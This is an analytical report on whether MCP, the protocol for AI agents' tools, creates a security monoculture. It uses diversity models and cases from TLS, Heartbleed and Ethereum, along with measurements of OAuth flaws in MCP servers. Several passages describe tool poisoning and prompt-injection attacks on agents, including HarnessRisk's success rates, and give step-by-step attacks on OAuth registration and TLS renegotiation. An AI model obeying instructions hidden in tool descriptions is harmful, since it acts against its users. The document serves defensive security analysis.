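Critics who cite Geer against MCP have to address his claim in the 2004 debate that only implementations, not protocols, can be monocultures. If a protocol could be a monoculture, he said, then TCP, one of the basic protocols of the internet, would be one, and it would be hard to explain why anything still worked. He thought engineers should build separate modules that communicate through well-defined interfaces, and a protocol is such an interface.

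Geer's example was a recent series of attacks on devices that used SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. SNMP messages relied on a notation called ASN.1, which was so complicated that virtually everyone used the same software to process it. Geer blamed this shared code, rather than SNMP itself, for the number of devices the attacks reached.

The example also shows how a specification can produce a monoculture in code. Developers will rely more on ready-made libraries when the rules are harder to implement. MCP's login procedure, with its token audiences, issuer checks and PKCE, gives them a strong reason to use an official SDK. Each new safeguard in the specification may therefore increase their dependence on a few libraries.

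Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, disagreed with Geer about standards. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), a workshop report he wrote with his colleague Ken Birman for the US Air Force, classed standards as a form of monoculture. Attackers have good reason to study a successful standard because it is widely used. If the rules of an interface are unwise, programs that follow them share the weakness even if they have no code in common.

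MCP's March 2025 rules had a flaw of this kind because they allowed reusable tokens. Geer's exemption therefore does not cover MCP's specification, but it explains why critics have to say whether they object to the common rules or the common code.

### A model of agents split among several protocols

A simple probability model shows what splitting agents among protocols can achieve. Suppose agents are divided equally among k protocols, each with probability p of a serious flaw in a given year. Such a flaw disables or compromises every agent that uses the protocol. The model assumes that flaws are independent, but in practice they may not be, because protocols can share login standards, libraries and language models.

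Let X be 1 for a protocol that fails and 0 for one that does not. The share of agents affected, S, is the average of X over the k protocols.

- Each X has an average of p, so the expected value of S is also p, whatever k is.
- Each X has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging k independent values divides the variance by k, so the variance of S is p(1 − p)/k.
- All the protocols fail with probability pᵏ.
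- At least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table uses p = 0.1. This is a round number for illustration, not an estimate of MCP's risk.

| | One protocol | Two protocols | Five protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of agents affected | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 30% | 21% | 13.4% |
| Chance of at least one incident | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| Chance that at least half of all agents are affected | 10% | 19% | 0.9% |
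| Chance that all agents are affected | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Expected damage, if damage is S² | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

As with the twelve teams and the forgotten check, diversity does not change the average, but it replaces a rare catastrophe with more frequent, smaller incidents. Geer's essay in ACM Queue describes a similar pattern in honeybees. Colonies whose queens had mated with many males caught infections as often as those whose queens had mated once, but the share of workers that survived varied less. Average survival was also higher, a benefit that does not appear in the model.

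Whether frequent small incidents are preferable to rare large ones depends on how damage grows with the number of agents lost. If losing all agents is exactly five times as bad as losing a fifth of them, one protocol and five do equally well. But damage may grow faster than that. If a fifth of a country's pharmacies lose the agents that order their stock, the other pharmacies can help the affected customers, but if all of them do, none can step in. Geer and colleagues make a similar point when they measure the damage from a wholesale failure by what still works afterwards.

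Squaring the share is a simple way to represent this. A total failure then causes damage of 1, and the failure of one of five protocols causes 0.2² = 0.04. The expected value of S² is the variance of S plus the square of its mean. The expected damage is therefore 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 for one protocol and 0.018 + 0.01 = 0.028 for five.

For a single protocol, S is always 0 or 1, so the expected damage equals the probability of failure. A single protocol therefore does as well as five only if joint review and faster repair reduce that probability from 10% to 2.8%. The proportional reduction must be larger when flaws are rarer. If each of the five protocols had a 1% chance of failure, the single protocol's chance would have to be about 0.2%, nearly five times lower.

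Other assumptions favour a single protocol. Every incident, however small, requires engineers to find the fault and customers to install an update. The expected number of incidents is 0.1 a year with one protocol and 0.5 with five. If this work adds a fixed cost per incident equal to 18% of the damage from a total failure, the expected annual cost is the same with one protocol or five, at 0.118 times that damage. If the fixed cost is higher, a single protocol is cheaper.

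Protocols rarely have equal shares. If one had 90% of agents and a rival had 10%, expected damage would fall only from 0.100 to 0.084, so a small competitor provides little protection. Under the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed, expected damage could not exceed 0.055. They claimed that the cap would make monoculture risk moot. That looks too strong, since half of all agents could still fail at once.

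The model also shows why companies might not diversify on their own. A company that uses one protocol has a 10% risk whether the rest of the world uses the same protocol or four others. It therefore has no private reason to avoid the popular protocol, even though expected damage to society is more than three times as high when everyone chooses it. Felten pointed out in 2004 that a customer who adopts a popular product increases the risk to its other users and has no incentive to take this externality into account.

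### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, returned to the subject in 2010. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* still called monocultures dangerous but found three flaws in the earlier analysis.

He argued that computers with the same operating system are less alike than potatoes of the same variety, because they sit behind different firewalls, run different antivirus programs and have different updates installed. The Storm worm, he wrote, infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Geer had already answered a version of this objection from the security specialist Marcus Ranum, saying that a monoculture requires a common vulnerability, not identical machines. Storm still suggests that computers can share a vulnerability without all failing together.

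Agents that share MCP also differ in their models, permissions and hosts, and experiments suggest that such differences affect security. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents resist hostile instructions hidden in their working material. It ran the language model GLM-5.2 through the same 128 cases in each of three harnesses. A harness is the software that manages a model's tools and permissions, and it performs many of the functions of an MCP host. Attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs with OpenClaw, 23.8% with Hermes and 12.6% with Nanobot. A flaw common to all three would probably have different consequences in each.

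If a flaw reaches only 1% of the agents on a protocol, the model's squared damage falls to a ten-thousandth of its former value, whether there is one protocol or five. Five protocols still do 3.6 times better than one, but the absolute benefit may no longer justify the cost of maintaining them.

Schneier's next objection was the cost of diversity. He argued that a company running two systems needs more money and expertise, though not twice as much, and that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Supporters of a single protocol claim the same economy of scale for MCP's authorization rules. Geer accepted that diversity is expensive, but he had noted in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that monocultures in farming need ever-increasing amounts of energy and fertiliser, so the initial savings may not last.

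Uniform systems can also share the work of detecting attacks. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that many copies of the same program watch for flaws and attacks and alert the rest when one detects something. Similarly, if one company's MCP gateway detected a tool with a malicious description, every other MCP gateway could search its own records for the same tool without translating between formats. With five protocols, a warning might apply to only a fifth of agents unless someone rewrote it for the others.

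Schneier's third objection was that two variants are little better than one, because the diversity that protects a species comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes. In the model, this is only partly true. Two protocols halve the variance, so moving from one to two reduces it as much as moving from two to infinitely many. But if losing half of all agents would be a catastrophe, Schneier is right. The chance of losing at least half is 10% with one protocol and 19% with two, and it takes five protocols to bring it down to 0.9%. A determined attacker can also combine several exploits; the Nimda worm, for example, had five ways into a computer.

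### An organisation that runs every protocol

Schneier added that a network is roughly as secure as its least secure part, so a diverse network is open to attacks on any of its components. The probability model leaves out this problem because it assigns each agent to one protocol and treats the agents as separate.

Suppose a company has to run all five protocols because its suppliers and software vendors chose different ones, and a serious flaw in any one protocol is enough to let an attacker into its systems. The company's yearly risk is then 41% instead of 10%. Each protocol's risk would have to fall to about 2.1% to bring the company's risk back to 10%.

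If every company were in this position, a flaw in any of the five protocols would expose every company. Each year there would be a 41% chance that the entire population was affected, and expected damage would be 0.41, about four times as high as with a single protocol. The benefit of diversity depends on different organisations relying on different protocols.

Having two popular protocols may not give the market for agents the diversity that would limit the damage from a flaw. A host that supports only one of them cannot use tools that support only the other, so its developer has a commercial reason to add both. If all developers did so, their hosts would contain the code for both protocols, and a flaw in either could affect every host.

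A company can limit the damage by keeping the protocols apart. It can give the agents on each protocol their own credentials and narrow permissions, and refuse requests between groups unless someone has approved that kind of request. If the separation works, a flaw in one protocol exposes only the systems behind it. But maintaining the separation takes skilled work from the same security staff who now have five protocols to understand.

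Diversity can also force an attacker to defeat every variant. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues describe a framework that runs several versions of a program on the same input and checks for any difference in their behaviour. They build the versions so that an input that compromises one should not compromise the others. If five protocols worked like this and had independent flaws, the chance that all five would fail in a year would be 0.001%.

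For agents, this might work when reading information. A host could request a bank balance through two protocols and stop if the answers differ. It is much harder for actions, since a payment sent through two protocols might go out twice unless the bank recognised the duplicate. Supporting several protocols provides this protection only if the host compares the results.

### Birman and Schneider on how attackers react

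In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) called the usual view of monocultures an oversimplification. They argued, based on how attackers are likely to react, that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Schneider explained their reasoning at greater length in his report on an October 2007 workshop, which had 18 speakers from universities and industry. The US Air Force planned to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers and wanted to know whether this was safe.

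The workshop report sorts attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by an administrator or user, such as a careless setting. A technology attack exploits a programming or design error in the software. A trust attack exploits misplaced trust between computers, so that an intruder who controls one can use it to enter others.

A monoculture affects each kind of attack differently. It helps against configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one careful setup for everyone. It makes technology attacks worse, because every system has the same error. For trust attacks, diversity can be more dangerous than a monoculture, because an attacker needs only one way into a group of computers that trust one another, and a mixed group offers more ways in.

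Birman and Schneider expected attackers to use the easiest method available. They believed configuration attacks were the most common, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead with its single setup. They expected attackers to turn next to errors in the software itself, which the Air Force would need automated diversity to defend against. The workshop had no data on which attacks were most common, though the report suggests that the National Security Agency probably did.

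Automated diversity changes the internal details of each copy of a program while leaving its function the same. Address space randomization in Windows Vista was the example in use at the time. Many attacks depend on knowing where code or data sits in memory. If each computer places it somewhere different, attack instructions that work on one machine point to the wrong place on the next, and the program usually crashes after a few steps. Administrators still have the convenience of a single product.

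Schneider's report lists several limits of the protection. It works only with a certain probability, and it turns a break-in into a crash, which is still a failure when a system must keep running. It also needs a good supply of secret random numbers. The techniques discussed did not cover programs in interpreted languages, which another program carries out step by step, and they could not help when the flaw was in an interface's own rules.

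The last two limits matter a lot for MCP. Its most widely used SDKs are for Python, an interpreted language, and TypeScript, which developers normally convert to JavaScript. Randomization can protect the software that runs these SDKs from memory errors, but it doesn't change the SDKs' logic. If a client doesn't check that a login code came from the expected issuer, it has the same flaw on every computer, wherever the program is loaded in memory.

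Tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description or output, does not depend on memory addresses either. The attack consists of ordinary sentences that the protocol is supposed to deliver intact. Developers could vary their agents' instructions or models, but this can also change how the agents do their legitimate work. Automated diversity is attractive because it doesn't change legitimate behaviour, and language models have no obvious equivalent.

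Birman and Schneider's case for a shared, expert configuration applies better to agent protocols. A company could restrict its employees to approved MCP servers, limit those servers' permissions and require confirmation before deletions. One protocol makes such a setup easier to write and check. The warning about trust attacks also applies, because a host often combines text from several servers in one conversation. A malicious server can then try to influence how the agent uses a legitimate one, and adding servers that speak another protocol would give attackers more places to start.

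### The Cloud Security Alliance's case against MCP

In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, applied the monoculture argument to MCP in a research note. It argued that agents built on a common pattern inherit a common weakness. Two of the note's figures appear to come from academic papers that measured something narrower than a protocol monoculture.

The rise from 27% to 65% matches a result in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools. It describes the share of all tool use that involved action tools, which let an agent change something rather than gather information or reason, between November 2024 and February 2026. The share rose mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. It is not the share of action tools among those that organisations have installed, and the study tracked downloads without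 observing whether anyone then called the tools.

Such a rise would make a failure more harmful under one protocol or five, since an attacker who controls an agent could do more with it. The study's results on AI-assisted development are more relevant to uniformity. The share of new MCP servers that developers wrote with help from AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and one assistant, Claude Code, accounted for 69% of the AI-coauthored servers. If that assistant tends to make a particular mistake, many servers by unrelated developers could contain it. Developers who used the same assistant to write servers for a rival protocol might well repeat the mistake there.

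The note also cites HarnessRisk, which found attack success rates from 12.6% to 80.9% across 14 combinations of model and harness. The configuration stage was the most vulnerable in all three harnesses. At this stage, an agent received untrusted setup instructions that could lead it to expose a password or weaken a security setting. The Alliance attributes this shared weakness to a design pattern that the harnesses inherited.

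That is possible, but Bai and colleagues compared harnesses and models, not protocols. An agent could follow bad setup advice with any protocol or with none. The result also resembles configuration attacks, and Birman and Schneider recommended more uniformity against those, with a single setup that experts prepare and users cannot easily change. To attribute the weakness to MCP, researchers would have to run the same cases with the same models and harnesses over a second protocol and find that fewer attacks succeed.

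## A third view: one specification, several independent implementations

A third group separates MCP's rules from the software that follows them, which the first two positions tend to treat as a single thing. Its members want agents to share one message format and one set of security rules, but they want several teams to write the code independently and users to have a choice of registries. A mistake in one team's code would then affect only the agents that run it, and the maintainers could still improve authorization for everyone by revising the rules.

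This arrangement also spares a company from running every protocol its suppliers use. If the suppliers use five implementations of one protocol, the company can run a single implementation and still reach all of them. Similarly, a bad entry in one registry reaches only the people who install from that registry, as long as other registries haven't copied it.

In 2003, Geer and colleagues wanted something close to this for operating systems. Whether independent implementations would protect agents depends on whether the flaws are in the code or in the specification, because writing the code separately does not prevent harm from a mistake in the specification. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has had a serious flaw of each kind.

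### The TLS renegotiation flaw of 2009

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on encryption keys. Older versions of TLS allowed renegotiation, which meant repeating the handshake within an existing connection, for example when a site required stronger proof of identity before opening a restricted page. The specification did not tie the new handshake to the previous one, so a site could not tell whether the same party had taken part in both.

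In 2009 Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa of the security company PhoneFactor found that an attacker positioned between a browser and a site could exploit this. Suppose a customer is ordering from an online shop that recognises its customers by a cookie:

1. The attacker intercepts the customer's opening handshake message and holds it back.
2. The attacker opens a separate TLS connection to the shop and sends the start of an order for delivery to the attacker's address, leaving the last line unfinished.
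3. The attacker passes the customer's handshake through this connection. The shop takes it for a renegotiation, while the customer's browser takes it for a first handshake.
4. The browser sends the customer's order, including the cookie. The shop attaches this text to the attacker's unfinished order, and so carries out the attacker's order with the customer's cookie.

The attacker could not read the shop's encrypted reply but could make the shop act in the customer's name. Any library that followed the specification and allowed renegotiation was open to the attack, however carefully its developers had written it.

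As an emergency measure, developers and site operators turned renegotiation off, which broke the sites that needed it. A permanent fix required changing the standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) did in February 2010 with RFC 5746. It requires a renegotiation to include a value computed from the previous handshake, while a first handshake includes an empty value. In the attack above, the browser sends an empty value, which doesn't match the one from the attacker's handshake, so the shop's server closes the connection.

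The developers of each library then had to add the new rule, and sites had to install the update. A browser could not detect the attack when it connected to a site that had not updated, so browser makers had to choose between leaving some users exposed and refusing to connect to much of the web. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed renegotiation.

### Heartbleed and the sites that escaped it

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a programming error in OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use for TLS. An optional TLS feature called heartbeat lets one side check that the other is still there by sending a short message, which the other side echoes. The message includes its own length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the site's private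 key. The standard already required software to discard such a message, so OpenSSL's developers only had to add the missing check and the protocol did not need to change.

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that the flaw initially exposed 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular. The range is wide because their scans began two days after disclosure, when many sites had already installed the fix. For the upper figure, they counted every site that still supported heartbeat and ran a web server known to be affected. For the lower figure, they used an earlier survey to estimate how many sites had features added to OpenSSL at the same time as heartbeat. Netcraft surveyed encrypted sites more broadly and found heartbeat enabled on 17.5%.

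Other TLS libraries, such as GnuTLS and NSS, either discarded the malformed message or did not support heartbeat, and Microsoft's web server was not vulnerable. Some sites that used OpenSSL also escaped because they ran an older version that lacked the feature. The Tor network, which hides its users' locations by relaying their traffic, shows the risk of having no choice of library. Its relays all used OpenSSL, and Durumeric and colleagues found heartbeat enabled on 97% of them.

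The 100 most popular sites had all installed the repair within 48 hours. Among the top million, the vulnerable share of encrypted sites fell from 11% after two days to 3% after almost two months. However, an attacker who had already copied a site's private key could still impersonate the site after the repair. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those that did kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

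OpenSSL was also inside at least 74 kinds of devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls and video-conferencing systems. Owners of these products could depend on OpenSSL without having chosen it, just as a developer can depend on an MCP SDK through a framework.

### What separate code can and cannot reduce

Durumeric and colleagues list 14 serious flaws in OpenSSL over 13 years. They attribute two to weaknesses in a protocol and the rest to errors in the code. If agent protocols had a similar ratio, separate implementations could confine most flaws to the agents that run the faulty code.

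The earlier probability model can show how much this would help. Let q be the yearly chance of a flaw in the specification that affects every agent, and p the chance of a flaw in any one implementation. With agents divided equally among k implementations and independent coding errors, the expected value of the squared share of agents affected is

q + (1 − q) × [p² + p(1 − p)/k].

In the table, the total risk with one implementation stays at 10% a year, as before, while the share that comes from the specification varies.

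| | Specification causes 1 in 7 failures | Specification causes half of failures |
|---|---|---|
| One implementation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Two implementations | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| Five implementations | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| Five separate protocols | 0.028 | 0.028 |

If specification flaws cause as small a share of failures in agent protocols as in OpenSSL, five implementations of one protocol provide most of the benefit of five protocols. If they cause half of all failures, five implementations provide only about half the benefit. The share for agents could well be higher than OpenSSL's. For example, every correct implementation of MCP is open to tool poisoning.

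### Ethereum's client programs

The Ethereum blockchain has a policy of running several implementations. Its validators deposit currency and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. They can choose among client programs such as Prysm, Lighthouse and Teku, which separate teams wrote to the same specification. A block becomes final when validators holding two thirds of the deposited currency have voted for it.

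The effect of a bug depends on the share of validators that use the faulty client. If a client used by more than one third of validators stops working, the rest cannot reach the two-thirds majority needed to finalise blocks until enough validators return. A client used by more than two thirds is more dangerous, because a bug could make its validators accept an invalid block and finalise it without anyone else's votes. The other clients would reject the block, and the network would split. Validators on the wrong side could not simply switch back, because Ethereum takes part of a validator's deposit if it casts conflicting votes.

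On 4 December 2025 nearly all nodes running Prysm ran out of computing resources because they repeatedly rebuilt past states of the ledger to check votes from nodes that were probably out of step with the network. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that over about four and a half hours the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and validators lost roughly 382 ether (Ethereum's currency) in rewards. Participation in the voting fell as low as 75%, but stayed above two thirds.

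The developers already had a setting that avoided the problem, and they announced it less than two hours after the trouble began. The other clients limited the damage but were still affected. According to *Post Fusaka issues summary*, blocks took much longer to travel across the network during the incident.

The same bug in Lighthouse would probably have done more harm. Offchain Labs cites an estimate that Lighthouse may have had more than 56% of the network shortly after the incident. At that share, losing its validators would have cut participation to below 44% and stopped finality. One client came close to the dangerous two-thirds share even though several were available.

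An earlier incident shows that separately written clients can fail together. In May 2023, participation dropped to 40% one day and 30.7% the next, and finality was delayed by about 25 minutes and then by about an hour. Prysm had only a third of the network, so it could not have caused the whole drop. Teku was also overloaded, because both programs did heavy calculations to check votes for old blocks. Those votes were valid under the specification, and some clients, including Lighthouse, sent them by default when a companion program stopped responding.

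Lighthouse kept running because it discarded old votes. Offchain Labs judged this the better choice in that case, but noted that it could have made matters worse if the network had really split. When developers make different choices where the specification leaves room, they can protect a network from a problem none of them foresaw.

MCP would benefit less than Ethereum from having several independent implementations. Ethereum's clients all check the same blocks, so a correct client can reject another's mistake. MCP servers mostly do different jobs, so if a bug makes a hospital's server return the wrong patient's record, no other implementation is checking the answer. Independent implementations would still limit how many servers had the bug.

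### The IETF's requirement of two implementations

Since 2011, under RFC 6410, the IETF has let a specification reach its top rank, Internet Standard, only if at least two independent implementations work together and have been widely and successfully used. A 1996 rule set a similar test for a middle rank, since abolished, and required the implementations to come from different code bases. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common way to evaluate AI agents, suggests testing whether a protocol is neutral between vendors by requiring two independent implementations to pass the same test suite.

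Passing the two-implementation test is good evidence that a specification is clear. If one team has relied on an unwritten assumption, a second team working from the text is likely to get a different result, and the two programs will fail to communicate. But programs can also communicate correctly while following an unsafe rule. In 2009, many independent implementations of TLS could renegotiate connections with one another, and the attack relied on that renegotiation working. The TLS version current at the time had only the IETF's entry rank, which generally requires no implementations, but requiring two would not have caught the flaw.

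The IETF also does not require the implementations to have similar shares of use. A standard could pass with one library on 99% of machines and another on 1%, and the second library would then do almost nothing to limit the damage from a flaw in the first.

### The lineage of the MCP SDKs

MCP has ten official SDKs, for TypeScript, Python, Java, Kotlin, C#, Swift, Rust, Go, Ruby and PHP. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project built the tenth, for PHP, with the PHP Foundation and the developers of the Symfony framework, and it arrived in September 2025. Hugging Face's *MCP Course documentation* lists Spring AI as the maintainer of the Java SDK, JetBrains for Kotlin, Microsoft for C# and loopwork-ai for Swift. It lists Anthropic as the maintainer of both the TypeScript and Python SDKs, the two most widely used.

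The SDKs are not copies of a single program. Their code is organised so differently that Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, had to convert all ten to a common form before comparing them. But a working group in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project keeps the SDKs consistent and sets shared design patterns "where sensible". The official definition of MCP's messages is a TypeScript file, which teams working in other languages have to translate. This evidence does not show whether any team also borrowed design decisions from an older SDK.

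Comparing the mistakes in two SDKs gives a better idea of how independent they are. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for rules in the November 2025 specification that the Python and TypeScript SDKs did not enforce. For rules about message format, their program compared the official definitions with the SDK's checks, then sent the SDK a message that broke the rule. For rules about behaviour, a language model flagged possible missing checks, which the researchers confirmed by reviewing the code and, where possible, running a test.

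They confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Seven were common to both, so 18 of the 25 different gaps were in only one SDK. For each of those 18, a developer who used the other SDK would have been safe.

Still, seven is far more than chance would produce. Of the specification's 254 format rules for individual fields, the Python SDK failed to enforce 11 and the TypeScript SDK 16. If the errors had been scattered at random, the expected overlap would be 11 × 16 / 254, or about 0.7, but it was five. Sun and colleagues suggest that some rules are hard to turn into working checks in either language. Common maintainers could be another reason, and the study cannot distinguish between the two.

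Developers can also leave out some rules without violating the specification. Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses in a 2025 version, of which only 59 were unconditional requirements. The specification only recommends, for instance, that a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, and they found that the TypeScript SDK sent this notice while the Python SDK did not. In their view, the omission lets a malicious server slip new instructions into a tool's description without warning. But an attacker who controls a server can suppress the notice whichever SDK the server uses, so the example shows that the SDKs differ but is weaker evidence that the difference is dangerous.

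### How many programs are built on the SDKs

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) gives a good estimate of how many applications that connect to servers use an official SDK. It used a language model to classify 1,710 of these applications on GitHub, and found that 81.1% used an official SDK and 18.9% had their own client code. The sample excluded projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and could not include the private code of commercial products. The study also counted each application once, regardless of how many users it had.

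The share of servers that use an official SDK is less certain. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) can't be used to estimate it, because it assumed that every server depends on a known SDK and discarded packages that did not. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 78,302 candidate server projects and more than 660,000 declared dependencies, but did not report how many projects use an official SDK. Researchers could calculate a share from these data, but would first have to remove the projects that are not really servers.

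Servers can also share code below the SDK. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that Java servers overwhelmingly relied on Spring, a general framework for Java programs. A serious flaw in Spring could affect many of these servers even if each developer had written their own MCP code.

The choice of SDK also depends on the programming language. An Ethereum validator can replace one complete client program with another, but a company with a Python server cannot switch to the Go SDK without rewriting the server. So ten SDKs offer less choice than ten interchangeable programs would, especially in an emergency.

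### The cost of maintaining ten SDKs

When the maintainers change a rule in the specification, ten teams have to change their code. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets different deadlines for them. A Tier 1 SDK must support new features before a new version of the specification comes out, and its maintainers must resolve critical bugs, including serious security flaws, within seven days. Tier 2 allows six months for features and two weeks for critical bugs, and Tier 3 has no deadline for either.

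In July 2026, only the four Tier 1 SDKs were ready on release day, with a fifth, for Rust, in beta. Developers using other SDKs had to wait for safeguards such as the mandatory issuer check or write them themselves. With a single code base, the maintainers could have released the check to everyone on the same day, though developers would still have had to install the update.

The work also requires people who understand both MCP's security rules and the language in question. If ten teams each have one such expert, they may have no one else who can review the code. Schneier's objection to the cost of diversity therefore applies to separate SDKs as well. An additional implementation reduces the damage from other teams' errors only if its own developers do not make many more errors.

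### Two readings of one message

Separate implementations can also create a weakness that neither would have alone. Suppose a company's gateway inspects every database request and blocks any that read the `salaries` table. An attacker sends a request with the `table` field twice, first with the value `products` and then with `salaries`. The standard for JSON, the text format that MCP uses, warns that programs handle repeated fields unpredictably. If the gateway keeps the first value and the server keeps the last, the gateway approves a request for products and the server returns the salaries.

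Attackers have long exploited similar differences between implementations on the web. In request smuggling, a proxy and the server behind it interpret the boundaries between requests differently, so an attacker can hide a forbidden request inside a permitted one. A gateway and a server that run the same code would normally interpret a message the same way.

The two SDKs that Sun and colleagues tested already handle some messages differently. When an MCP server asks the host's language model to generate text, it can include a number from 0 to 1 for how much cost matters. The Python SDK accepted a value of 1001, while the TypeScript SDK enforced the limits. For several fields that should contain web addresses, the Python SDK checked the address, while the TypeScript SDK accepted malformed text. An attacker could exploit these differences when one program relies on a check by another that interprets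 the message differently.

The maintainers could reduce this danger by requiring every implementation to reject ambiguous messages and testing whether it does. When Sun and colleagues ran the project's official test suite on the same two SDKs, both passed all 42 applicable checks, and the suite found none of the gaps. It sent mostly well-formed messages, which both SDKs handled correctly.

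## Do safeguards written into the standard reach the servers in use?

MCP's maintainers can publish a better authorization rule in a day, but it protects users only after SDK maintainers build it into their libraries, developers update to those libraries, and server operators deploy the new version. If few servers adopt the rule, agents gain little from sharing a standard. Researchers have begun to check adoption by searching the open internet for MCP servers and testing how they handle logins.

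### The scan of 7,973 remote servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They searched for traces that MCP software leaves in its replies, such as `tools/list`, and excluded ordinary web pages, which left 28,715 candidate addresses. A script then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered in the right format. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

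| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

An API key works like a password for a program, and anyone who has it can use the server. Operators often choose keys for servers with a single user, where a key can be adequate. But keys don't provide the login, consent and step-by-step permissions in MCP's authorization rules.

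The 40.55% is less alarming than it looks. A server that reports the weather may not need a login, and MCP doesn't require one. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the unauthenticated servers, most turned out to be tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, intended for internal use. The company had left out authentication by mistake, so anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. This server and a demonstration count equally toward the percentage, which doesn't show how many agents used either.

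FOFA and Shodan can also miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which place another company's machines in front of a server. Large companies often use both firewalls and these networks, so the sample probably overrepresents small operators and hobby projects.

Fewer than a third of the servers in the study used OAuth, which MCP had made its official authorization method in March 2025, fourteen months before the study appeared in May 2026. Some of the observations are older than the publication date suggests, since the customer database has a vulnerability number from 2025. Operators had adopted the optional safeguard unevenly, but the study can't show how many of those without it needed it.

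### Nine tests on 119 servers

The researchers could test only OAuth servers that let an unfamiliar client register itself, and 1,118 of the 2,428 advertised this feature, called dynamic client registration. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication, and seven whose login was incomplete. Another 573 could not be tested: 316 had strict corporate access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 advertised a registration page that did not exist. This left 119 servers to test.

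The researchers connected to each server from Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic. Their software searched the recordings for missing protections. It also tested whether the servers accepted altered requests, such as ones with a different return address or a used login code. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers checked each by hand and rejected 54. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

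| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted registration | Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| Optional PKCE | The authorization server accepts a login without PKCE, or with a form that reveals the secret | 81 (68.1%) |
| Incomplete consent page | The user cannot see where the login code will go | 72 (60.5%) |
| Unchecked return address | The server sends the code to an address that the client did not register | 28 (23.5%) |
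| Unregistered clients | The server accepts a client identifier that it never issued | 12 (10.1%) |
| No PKCE at the second login | The MCP server requires PKCE from its clients but omits it when it logs in to a service behind it | 12 (10.1%) |
| Unprotected routing data | An attacker can edit the data that tell the MCP server where to send the code | 7 (5.9%) |
| Reusable code | The same login code works more than once | 6 (5.0%) |
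| Weak request identifier | An attacker can forge a login request in the user's browser | 3 (2.5%) |

Every server had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335, so the published figures contain a small error. The two types of client registration flaw together affected 115 servers, or 96.6%.

The PKCE result shows how a mandatory rule can fail. MCP clients must abandon a login if the authorization server does not advertise PKCE, but a server can advertise it and still accept logins without it, so an attacker who writes the login request can leave it out. One server in the study, which let agents edit documents in a shared workspace, accepted both a changed return address and a login without PKCE. An attacker could have sent a user a link with both changes, received the authorization code and exchanged it for a token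 for the user's account.

OAuth flaws are common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 100 login providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE could be removed or weakened at 43% of the providers that supported it. So the finding that every MCP server had a flaw doesn't set MCP far apart from ordinary web logins. The PKCE figure is worse for MCP, but the two studies selected their servers differently.

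MCP requires servers to reject tokens intended for other servers, but none of the nine tests checks whether they do. The rule stops the recipe server from using its token at the file store, and it is among the best examples of MCP's maintainers closing a security hole for everyone at once. The number of servers that follow it is unknown.

### Dynamic client registration as a common flaw

Unrestricted registration exposes users to a simple attack:

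1. The attacker registers a new client with the authorization server and gives an address of their own as the place to send login codes.
2. The attacker sends the user a login link for that client.
3. The user logs in on the genuine page and approves.
4. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

PKCE does not help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The user's last chance to notice the attack is the consent page, but on 72 of the 119 servers that page did not show where the code would go. Seven of the nine vulnerability numbers the researchers obtained concern this flaw.

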